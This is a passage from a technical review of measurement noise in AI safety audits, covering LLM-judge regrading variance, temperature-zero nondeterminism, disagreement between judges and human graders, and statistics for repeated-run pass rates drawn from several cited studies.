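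The same problem affects the 44.7% of score variance that *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes to inconsistency. In that experiment, two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 questions from 1 to 10, 50 times each. The intraclass correlation between repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. But the answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the answers' real quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up about 8% of the variance. An auditor applying the result elsewhere should therefore use the 0.6 points rather than the percentage.

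The two models also judged which answer in each pair was better, again 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a few close pairs produced most of the reversals. The reversals combine regrading noise with any effect of answer order, since the experiment put the answers in random order each time and a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would also produce reversals. Answer order doesn't affect the separate 1-to-10 scores.

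Repeating the grading helps, but only slowly for close cases. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 verdicts matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, even the majority of 15 verdicts matched it only 90% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* calls the minority verdicts incorrect, but the majority of 50 is only the answer that this judge gives most often. If the judge is biased, more repetition will reproduce the bias more reliably.

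### Rerunning a judge and changing its version

Many auditors try to avoid regrading noise by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether this works. Ten models each answered the prompts of several benchmarks once. Four judges on Google's cloud platform then graded the stored answers ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, they gave each answer a score from 1 to 10.

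| Judge | Arena-Hard: chance that two runs disagree | AlpacaEval 2: chance that two runs disagree | MT-Bench: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 7.64 |

These percentages are not comparable with the 13.6% in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which counts verdicts that go against the majority. If 14% of the verdicts on one output go against the majority, about 24% of pairs of verdicts disagree. The real rates may also be higher than the table shows, because Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply to a repeated request. Caching could explain part of Haiku's apparent consistency.

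When Gemini graded the same Arena-Hard comparisons repeatedly, its verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of them. In those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. With 500 prompts per model, these reversals mostly averaged out, and the top five models in Gemini's ranking were the same in every run. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

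Changing the judge's version affected the rankings more than rerunning the same version. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same Sonnet version ranked about 2 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, while Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 5. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 differed on about 8, though some of that may be because the two judges treated long answers that the experiment had cut off differently.

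The change of version matters even more to an auditor who reports an absolute score. Sonnet 4.6 gave the MT-Bench answers a mean score 0.69 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. An auditor who upgraded the judge between two audits could report a clear decline in a system that had not changed. Regrading the old outputs with the new judge would expose the mistake.

### What a deterministic judge hides

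At temperature zero, a judge always chooses its most probable token. Suppose a judge has a 40% probability of answering "unsafe" for each of 100 borderline outputs. With sampling, the judge marks about 40 of them unsafe, and a second run marks a different set of about 40, so the auditor can see that these are close calls. At temperature zero, the judge marks none of them unsafe in any run, so the auditor can't distinguish them from outputs that are clearly safe.

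The uncertainty remains and can cause a sudden change in the score. If a small edit to the rubric raises the probability of "unsafe" from 40% to 55%, the sampling judge's count rises from about 40 to about 55, while the deterministic judge's count jumps from 0 to 100. Messing adds that many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. At temperature zero, the first few tokens commit such a judge to a single line of reasoning, which may not be typical of what it would produce with sampling.

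With sampling turned off, judges were 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than in an average single sampled run. This difference is no larger than the normal variation between runs, so it doesn't really support Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate. Auditors lose out more clearly because repeated verdicts are all the same, so averaging them gains nothing. The majority verdict of three sampled runs was 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than the deterministic verdict.

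Setting the temperature to zero does not make hosted judges fully repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that it cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from the provider's hardware and batching, so it is a poor measure of the judge's uncertainty. An auditor can measure that uncertainty by repeating the grading at a nonzero temperature or, if the provider reveals them, by reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

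### Several judges on the same text

Different judges usually disagree more than one judge disagrees with itself. *MÖVE* reports that the standard deviation between judges is 2 to 4 times that of one judge regrading the same output. The ratio of variances is about 5 for faithfulness (whether a source text supports an answer) and about 17 for noise sensitivity. The regrading figures come only from GPT-4o mini at temperature zero. The other two judges, or GPT-4o mini at a higher temperature, might be less consistent.

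The judges differed partly because some scored consistently higher than others. Mistral Large 3's faithfulness scores averaged 0.898, and GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.823. The judges also disagreed about which outputs were better. Alpha between them was only 0.42 to 0.68, depending on the measure, and the correlation between their rankings was almost the same, whereas a consistent offset would have lowered alpha without affecting the rankings. When the researchers read the disputed cases, they found that GPT-4o mini rejected an answer unless the source explicitly stated a causal link, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences.

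In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score what managers said in 1,946 earnings calls, in which companies answer questions from financial analysts. The models scored qualities such as sentiment, uncertainty and integrity. The texts are human speech, so no model was grading output from its own company's models. Averaged over 13 measures, real differences between the texts made up 34.4% of the variance and grader offsets 33.4%. Each model scored each text only once, so the remaining 32.2% combines grader-by-item disagreement with regrading noise.

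The measures varied widely around these averages. The texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores. So even if LLM judges agree about whether an answer is polite, an auditor can't assume they will agree about whether it is honest.

The seven models' average score for uncertainty ranked the calls reliably, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.90. But its index of dependability was only 0.65, because how high the scores were depended heavily on which models were in the panel.

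The models' stated confidence didn't help identify reliable scores. The average correlation between two models was 0.52 overall and 0.48 on texts where both reported above-average confidence. Newer models still disagree, but less. When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026, the correlation between the OpenAI and Google scores for how clearly managers answered rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

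### 50,760 gradings of 141 outputs

Messing varied the judge, the wording of the grading prompt and the judge's temperature in a single experiment. The experiment used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three for each of 12 hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Four systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, answered every prompt once. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 prompt-response pairs.

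Each of three LLM judges marked every response safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five wordings of the grading prompt and three temperatures. That made 360 gradings per response and 50,760 in total, which cost about $12.

The judges marked 94% of the responses safe and were unanimous about most of them. Grader-by-item disagreement made up 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts, while the wording of the grading prompt and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges found similar overall rates of unsafe responses but flagged different ones, and they often differed over whether a refusal was adequate. The disagreement's share of the variance stayed between 33% and 45% whichever judge Messing left out, so no single judge caused it.

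The 43.9% applies to a verdict on one response. It is a different figure from the 43.8% of the variance in the summary score that Messing attributes to the choice of judge. In a summary of 141 items, everything except the offsets averages out, so an offset component about a fiftieth as large as the disagreement component is enough to have more effect. The percentages also depend on the scale. When Messing analysed the same verdicts as log-odds, grader-by-item disagreement made up 87% of the variance.

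Wording mattered more in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. This is probably because those judges were comparing answers of nearly equal quality, so a small change in wording could change the verdict. Most of Messing's responses were clearly safe under any wording. In audits where most outputs are borderline, wording will probably matter more than it did for Messing.

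Having the same judge grade an output repeatedly was a poor use of money for the summary score. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 3%. But repetition was necessary to measure how noisy the judges were. The variance left after accounting for the judge, wording and temperature ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, so regrading noise can be negligible for one hazard and noticeable for another.

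Anyone who can choose the grading setup can exploit these differences. Using variances from a separate test that scored texts from 1 to 5, Messing simulated a developer who tries ten setups and reports the best result. The reported score was 0.26 points too high on average. Averaging over three judges and five wordings cut this excess by 46%.

These gradings can't measure output variance, because each system answered each prompt only once. More gradings of the same responses, however many, would show more exactly how the judges assess them, but not how often each system would produce an unsafe response. Using four systems doesn't help either, because differences between their responses reflect both chance and differences between the systems. A second response for each of the 141 pairs would supply the missing data, and having each judge grade it once would take only 423 gradings.

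### When every judge agrees

Repeated grading finds outputs on which verdicts differ, but a panel can also agree on a wrong verdict, because language models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a way to estimate the risk of error for each item without knowing the correct answer. The method uses the probabilities that judges assign to the possible verdicts, so they don't need to grade an item more than once.

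The method applies to judges that choose between two answers, A and B. It models the log-odds that a judge prefers A:

log-odds = sensitivity × item preference + judge offset + condition + judge-by-condition + remainder

The item preference is how strongly the panel favours A. The sensitivity is how closely one judge follows that preference, and the judge offset is that judge's general tendency to prefer answers labelled A. A condition is a change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as showing B first. The method flags an item as risky if the panel has no clear preference, if a judge's probability differs from what the other judges' responses predict, or if the verdict depends on the condition.

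On one item from Chatbot Arena, every judge preferred A, although the reference answer was B. A vote count would have shown no risk, but the method gave the item a risk score of 0.967 out of 1 because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to a change in condition.

Across the Chatbot Arena items, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. In the half that the method rated least risky, the panel was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% in the half with the least divided votes. The method is useful for deciding which outputs a person should check, but nearly one in five verdicts in the safer half was still wrong. The item preference is also only the panel's consensus, so the method cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes confidently under every condition.

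### People as graders

Researchers usually check LLM judges against people, who also disagree. Haldar and Hockenmaier examined SummEval, which contains 1,700 machine-written summaries, each scored by three experts and five crowd workers. Alpha among the experts was 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Among the crowd workers it was about 0.5 for every quality. Between the two groups it never exceeded 0.25. The crowd workers agreed moderately with one another but applied standards that the experts didn't share, so agreement within one panel is not evidence that a different kind of panel would give similar scores.

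Averaging helps with people as it does with LLM judges. If one expert's relevance score has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three experts has a reliability of about 0.67 and the average of nine about 0.86. Messing reports nearly the same pattern for nine people who judged answers about state institutions, with an alpha of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.85 for their average. A panel's average can therefore be reliable even when any one member's scores poorly predict the others'.

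Disagreement among people also affects how to interpret an LLM judge's results. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.48 among people and 0.43 between people and Qwen3. An auditor who saw only the 0.43 might attribute the disagreement to the judge, although people agreed with one another only slightly better.

How much people's scores vary when they grade the same output again is much less well documented. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether the same person would give the same score twice, although researchers routinely measure this for essay markers and in clinical diagnosis. An auditor can collect this data by putting some outputs in each person's queue twice. The copies should be far enough apart that the grader doesn't remember the first score, which isn't a concern with an LLM judge that handles each request separately. If the gap is months long, the person's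 standards may also have changed.

### Error, an unclear rubric or different values

A variance analysis treats disagreement between graders as error, which assumes that each output has one correct score. That assumption is often doubtful. Two graders may understand a refusal in a conversation about self-harm the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable if it doesn't suggest where to find help. They may disagree because they value different things or because the rubric doesn't cover this case.

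*MÖVE* partly accepts this objection. It notes that people typically reach an alpha of 0.4 to 0.7 when judging whether summaries are faithful and correct, about the same as the LLM judges, and infers that much of the disagreement comes from the task itself. It also suggests that a strict judge may be preferable for public administration, where unsupported statements do more harm. That is a reason to choose a strict standard, but it doesn't show that the lenient judge made a mistake.

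But people and LLM judges can disagree equally often for different reasons. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether their judges disagreed because the texts were ambiguous. If the texts were ambiguous, earnings calls that divided the judges should also have divided financial analysts and investors. They found no such relationship with analysts' forecasts, trading volume or price swings. This is only weak evidence against ambiguity, because analysts can agree about a company's future earnings while disagreeing about how clearly its managers spoke.

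Two of their examples are more informative because they show where the judges diverged. In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave a political-risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's model mentioned the same discussion but gave a score of 0. Both had found the relevant passage but differed over whether tariffs count as political risk, which the rubric's author could settle in a sentence.

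The other example has similar statistics, but the disagreement was plain error. The models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. This was the most precisely defined of the 13 measures, yet the models agreed on it least, with an average correlation of 0.23. Some models put the word count at about a tenth of the true figure, and one at more than twice the true figure. Using the correct word counts raised the correlation to 0.47. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a question is a matter of opinion, and models can disagree even when the rubric is detailed.

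Grading the same output repeatedly can show whether a disagreement between graders is stable. If one grader marks an output unsafe in five of ten gradings, that grader's own verdicts vary so much that a different verdict from someone else is weak evidence of different values. If one grader marks it unsafe all ten times and another never does, chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But a grader that always miscounts words in the same way will also disagree consistently with one that counts correctly, so a stable disagreement doesn't show that both views are legitimate.

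To find the cause of a disagreement, the auditor has to change something other than the number of gradings. Where a correct answer exists, as with a word count, the auditor can check it to identify the error. Where the rubric is unclear, the auditor can rewrite it and have the same graders score the same stored outputs again. If the disagreement disappears, the old wording was probably responsible. But a rise in agreement alone doesn't show whether graders corrected mistakes or moved towards one another's opinions. Either could explain why, in SummEval, a standard measure of agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 in a first round to 0.71 in a second.

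If graders still disagree despite a clear rubric and a check of the facts, the disagreement is more likely to reflect their values, especially if it is mainly between groups of graders. An average is then a poor summary. If one group finds 5% of a chatbot's answers unacceptable and an equally large group finds 25% unacceptable, the 15% average describes neither group's view. The auditor can report both figures, and a regulator can decide which standard should apply.

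## Experiments that run the same prompt again

To see what else a system might have answered, a researcher sends the same prompt many times and scores every output with the same grader. Regrading stored outputs can't show this. The best grader is a program, such as a set of tests for computer code, because it gives the same output almost the same score every time.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked AI agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran six pairings of an agent with a language model 52 times each. The score was the probability that the delivered program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. Rerunning a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002, while separate runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Nearly all the variation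 therefore came from the agents and the services behind them. This standard deviation was also larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

### Deliberate sampling

Much of this variation comes from sampling. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single different draw can change the rest of the output. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) repeated a set of prompts on two small models at a temperature of 0.7. Almost every answer was worded differently, which matters to an audit only if it changes the grade.

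A small difference in an agent's wording can lead to a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. At its usual temperature of 1.0, one agent's runs typically diverged by the fifth token. In another case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

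Those last two runs were at temperature zero, where deliberate sampling plays no part.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Computing a model's raw score for each token takes a very large number of additions. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1000 + 4 as 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

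*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the varying order of additions to the way servers batch requests. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A busy server forms larger batches, so the result for one user's request depends on how many other people are using the service. The paper shows that the common explanation, that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

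These rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding barely affects probabilities near 0 or 1 and has most effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model is about as likely to refuse a request as to answer it, its token probabilities may be in this range. Setting a fixed seed makes software repeat the same random draws, but it doesn't prevent rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling and not the arithmetic.

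To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The lab then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When it ran the test again, all 1,000 answers were identical.

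The fix made the service slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. Only whoever runs the model can apply the fix, so an auditor who uses a provider's endpoint can't.

Yuan and colleagues studied how the effect depends on numerical precision. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, which is fewer than three problems. With FP32, which keeps about seven digits, it was zero. On a 500-problem test, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points with BF16 and 0.12 with FP32, although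 the text of over 90% of its BF16 answers differed. FP32 takes twice the memory and time.

These figures come from repeating tests on different equipment, so they don't show how much identical reruns would vary. Bjarnason and colleagues did make identical reruns, and found that setting the temperature to zero did not make their agents' scores more stable. It did lower one agent's solve rate, from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4%. If a system's users receive sampled answers, an audit at temperature zero may therefore report a different failure rate from the one they experience.

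### How much scores vary between runs

A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. Averages over many tasks vary much less. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on all 500 problems, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a developer who reported only the best run could claim a sizeable improvement that was mostly luck. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. These numbers apply only to differences on the same 500 problems.

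Newer models also vary between runs. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, repeated every combination of model and condition three times and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points. It treats two single runs as no different if their scores are less than 1.93 points apart. GPT-6 Astra varied least and Kimi K3 most, but three repeats are too few to measure the variability of any one combination well.

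The variation often comes from a minority of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases, and on 16 of them the agent passed a formal check in some runs but not others. *AgentLens* also uses an LLM judge for part of its score, but the formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance between runs, so the agent's work varied and not just the judge's scoring.

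Models also vary in whether they refuse the same harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts produced answers that did not all receive the same label.

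| Model | Prompts with more than one label in five runs, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These percentages depend on the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to see a different label. They also depend on which labels are used. Over all 20 runs, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as full compliance. The models were least consistent about requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether complying is harmful.

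### Pass rates with several outputs per prompt

If a system passes on one prompt with probability p, the share of passes in R outputs has a variance of p(1 − p)/R. This is the binomial formula, and it assumes that every output has the same chance of passing. An audit with N prompts usually breaks that assumption, because some prompts are harder than others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the overall pass rate as:

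variance = (B + W/R) / N

B is the variance of p from prompt to prompt, and W is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. This is the general formula for an audit's mean score without the grader terms. Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the W part.

Suppose a system always fails on 5 of an auditor's 100 prompts and never fails on the rest. The auditor sends each prompt ten times and counts 50 failures in 1,000 outputs. Applying the binomial formula to all 1,000 outputs gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But the nine extra outputs per prompt only repeat the first result, so the auditor has learned about only 100 prompts. The binomial figure is therefore too small if the 5% is an estimate for other prompts of the same kind, where the standard error is 2.2 points, and too large if it is an estimate for these 100 prompts, where the error is zero.

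Real data are less extreme but show the same problem. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and an automatic judge. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The binomial formula gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems. For a typical model, 495 outputs provided only about as much evidence about new problems as 124 independent outputs would. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for a typical model and 23% at most. Repetition would help more at a higher temperature than the study's 0.3, or with more problems of medium difficulty.

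Repeated runs may also be more useful for testing agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated runs on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, had an intraclass correlation of 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model. Differences between runs of the same question therefore made up 23 to 70% of the variance, compared with 5 to 41% in the programming study.

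In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that when pairs of models answer the same questions, variation between outputs usually matters more than variation between questions. Pairing cancels out much of the questions' effect but not the randomness in the models' outputs, which is why this result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. On a coding test with 164 questions, the scores of two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing. Matching results by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many outputs per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeating prompts is therefore more useful for comparing two systems, or two versions of one system, than for estimating a single system's failure rate on new prompts.

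### Two faultless auditors

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. Two auditors each send the prompt 20 times and grade every answer correctly. The probability that an auditor sees no harmful answer is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, so the probability of seeing at least one is 0.33. If each auditor calls the system unsafe after seeing any harmful answer, they reach opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.33 × 0.67, or 44%. They both miss the problem 45% of the time and both find it 11% of the time.

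| Outputs per auditor | Each auditor sees a failure | Opposite verdicts | Pooled sample contains a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| 50 | 64% | 46% | 87% |
| 150 | 95% | 9% | 99.8% |

Somewhat larger samples don't make the auditors agree more often. The auditors are most likely to disagree when each has an even chance of seeing a failure, which happens at about 34 outputs each. Disagreement becomes uncommon only when both have enough outputs to be almost sure of seeing a failure.

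The auditors' data conflict much less than their verdicts. If one sees no failures in 20 outputs and the other sees one, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are 0 to 17% and 0.1 to 25%, and both include 2%. Pooling the samples gives one failure in 40, or 2.5%, with an interval from 0.1 to 13%. This estimate is more precise and leaves only one verdict to report, but that verdict still depends on chance. If the true failure rate is 2%, a pooled sample of 40 contains no failures 45% of the time. Pooling also makes the rule stricter, since a larger sample is more likely to contain at least one failure. The auditors should pool their counts and report a rate with an interval rather than combine two verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe".

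The value of pooling also depends on how the 2% failure rate arises. If 2% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the others never do, two auditors who use the same 20 prompts will always agree. Their pooled sample has the same 33% chance of containing a failure as either sample alone. If each auditor used 20 different prompts, the chance would rise to 55%.

### Protocols for repeated queries

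Žatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes a protocol for audits of which brands chatbots recommend. The auditor records the endpoint, model name and date of every query, and checks whether earlier and later answers differ, in case the system changed during the audit. A small pilot study determines the number of runs:

runs per prompt = 4 × variance between runs / variance between prompts

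This gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.80. In a study of 250 questions, the two variances were 0.080 and 0.414, so the formula gives 0.77 runs and a single run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, the coefficient with five runs was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52, and the pilot data were not enough to determine how many runs were needed.

The formula shows only whether the runs can reliably distinguish the prompts. Detecting a difference between two particular prompts can take far more runs. In Žatuchin's simulations, five runs of each prompt had a 15 to 19% chance of detecting a large difference, and an 80% chance required 15 to 25 runs. An auditor who wants to know how often one prompt produces a harmful answer needs another calculation, like the one for the two auditors.

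The first version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Žatuchin withdrew them after finding that the results behind them came from synthetic data. Žatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the protocol. The protocol's evidence comes entirely from brand recommendations, so safety auditors should use the pilot but not rely on the particular numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend a pilot with two or three runs per prompt, and they account for the cost of writing new prompts. The most efficient number of runs per prompt is √[(W/B) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of an output)]. In their data W/B was about 0.28, so if a new prompt costs 25 times as much as an output, the best number is about 2.6. If new prompts are free, one output per prompt gives the best precision.

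Larsen recommends at least three outputs per prompt, because the most common label among three matched the most common label among all 20 about 95% of the time. This method identifies a model's usual response reasonably well but is poor at detecting rare harm. A prompt with 17 refusals and 3 harmful answers counts as a refusal, even though a user who repeats it will probably get a harmful answer within a few attempts. Auditors should report how often the model fails on each prompt as well as the most common label.

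The order of the queries matters too. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* ran its standard agent in the same job queue as the agents it was testing. If an auditor compares two systems on the same service this way, a busy hour or a change in the service is likely to affect both rather than look like a difference between them.

### What the grader adds to the result

Repeating a prompt does not remove a grader's consistent tendency to score high or low. Larsen had two LLM judges label the same 35,005 answers. Llama 3.1 70B marked 5.6% of them as full compliance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 8.3%.

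If a judge grades identical answers differently, the system can appear to change its behaviour when it hasn't. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers in all five runs on 154 of the prompts, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 9 of them. These 9 are among the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 appeared to change its behaviour. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, its inconsistency alone would have produced about 51 of the 81, though prompts with identical answers may not be typical. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of the 643 prompts with identical answers, so an auditor can't assume that a judge is equally consistent about every system.

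Automated checks make mistakes as well. Tests may accept faulty code because they don't check for the fault. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3% of runs failed for taking too long. The judge's timing can vary enough for identical code to pass on one submission and fail on another.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a system is safe, but an LLM judge wrongly marks each output unsafe with a 1% probability, independently of the others. An auditor who collects 20 outputs has an 18% chance of reporting a failure, and one who collects 150 has a 78% chance. Having a person check every flagged output would remove most of these false alarms. The person should also check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, to look for harmful ones it missed.

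## Experiments that repeat both the output and the grading

When an auditor sends a prompt several times and grades each output once, the scores may differ because of the outputs or because of the grading. Suppose an LLM judge passes half of a system's outputs. Half of them may be good and the judge may recognise them every time, or all of them may be borderline and the judge may pass each one with a probability of 50%. The scores look the same in both cases. *RAR^2* (2026), a method for training models on rubric scores, expresses this for pass/fail verdicts as:

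variance of verdicts = variance of q between outputs + average of q(1 − q)

The probability that the judge passes a particular output is q. In the first case q is always 0 or 1, so the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. In the second case q is always 0.5, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. Grading each output twice distinguishes the cases, because the two verdicts on an output always match in the first case and match half the time in the second.

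### Three responses, each graded three times

Microsoft used this design in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, which tests how well chatbots understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The researchers put 120 professional questions to each chatbot three times through its public website. Experts had broken the reference answers into 5,414 claims, and three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether a response stated each claim. The same panel graded every response three times, which gave nine scores per chatbot.

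| Chatbot | Score | 95% interval | SD between responses | SD between regradings | SD of all nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | ±1.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | ±0.61 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | ±0.91 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Microsoft labels the last three columns "Var", but they contain standard deviations (SD) in percentage points. Its reported ratios between response noise and grading noise, which range from 1.6 to 3.1, are therefore ratios of standard deviations, and the ratios of variances are larger.

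The spread between responses still contains some grading noise. Each response's score is an average of three gradings, which keeps a third of the regrading variance. For GPT-5.5, removing it gives:

output variance = 0.45² − 0.15²/3 = 0.2025 − 0.0075 = 0.195

The correction hardly changes the standard deviation for GPT-5.5, which becomes 0.44 points. The corrected values for Claude and Gemini are 0.23 and 0.36. Output variance is then about 8.7 times the regrading variance for GPT-5.5, 2.4 times for Claude and 3.9 times for Gemini.

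These ratios are rough because they depend on only three responses per question. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's standard deviation of 0.45 runs from about 0.23 to 2.8. Microsoft also tested five other reasoning settings of GPT-5.5, with three responses each, and the standard deviations implied by its intervals range from 0.31 to 1.44. Chance alone could produce differences that large. The researchers collected the responses over more than six weeks, so any change a company made to its chatbot in that time would also count as output variance.

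The variation between responses can also depend on how questions are weighted. Microsoft's main score gives every claim equal weight, so questions with many claims count more. When every question counts equally, Gemini's standard deviation between responses rises from 0.37 to 0.91, while GPT-5.5's stays at 0.45.

### Why nine runs are not nine independent results

An analyst who treated GPT-5.5's nine scores as independent would divide 0.41 by the square root of nine and report a 95% interval of about ±0.32 points, less than a third of the correct width. If GPT-5.5 happened to give an unusually good set of responses, all three gradings of that set would be high, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about the chatbot.

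The variance of the average is 0.195/3 + 0.0225/9, or 0.0675, so the nine runs are about as informative as 3.2 independent ones. Grading each response a thousand times would reduce the variance only to 0.065. Microsoft therefore calculated its intervals from the three response averages. It graded responses from the other reasoning settings only once because it decided that regrading them was not worth the money.

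The intervals for the top two chatbots don't overlap, but they account only for variation across new responses to the same 120 questions, graded by the same panel.

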